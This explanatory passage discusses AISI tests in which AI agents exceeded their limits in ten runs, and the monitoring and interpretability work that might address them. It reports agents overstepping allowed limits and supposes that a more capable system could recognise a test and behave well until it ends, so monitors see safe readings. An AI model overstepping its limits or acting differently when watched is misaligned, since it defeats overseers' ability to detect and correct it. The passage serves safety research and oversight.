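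The remedies still differ. AISI is tightening its controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that agents can complete each task in the intended way. Better monitoring can stop an agent even if nobody understands why it misbehaves, and it helps whether the agent or its user has bad intentions. But it works only if the monitor recognises the misbehaviour. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Like the operators of the chemical plant, the testers would then see safe readings and have no fault to correct.

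Alignment researchers could use AISI's records to work on this problem. For example, they could compare the ten runs in which agents exceeded their limits with the runs in which they didn't, and look for differences inside the models that predict misbehaviour. They would need access to the models as well as the records, and would still have to find out whether the same signs appear in a system that is trying to hide them.
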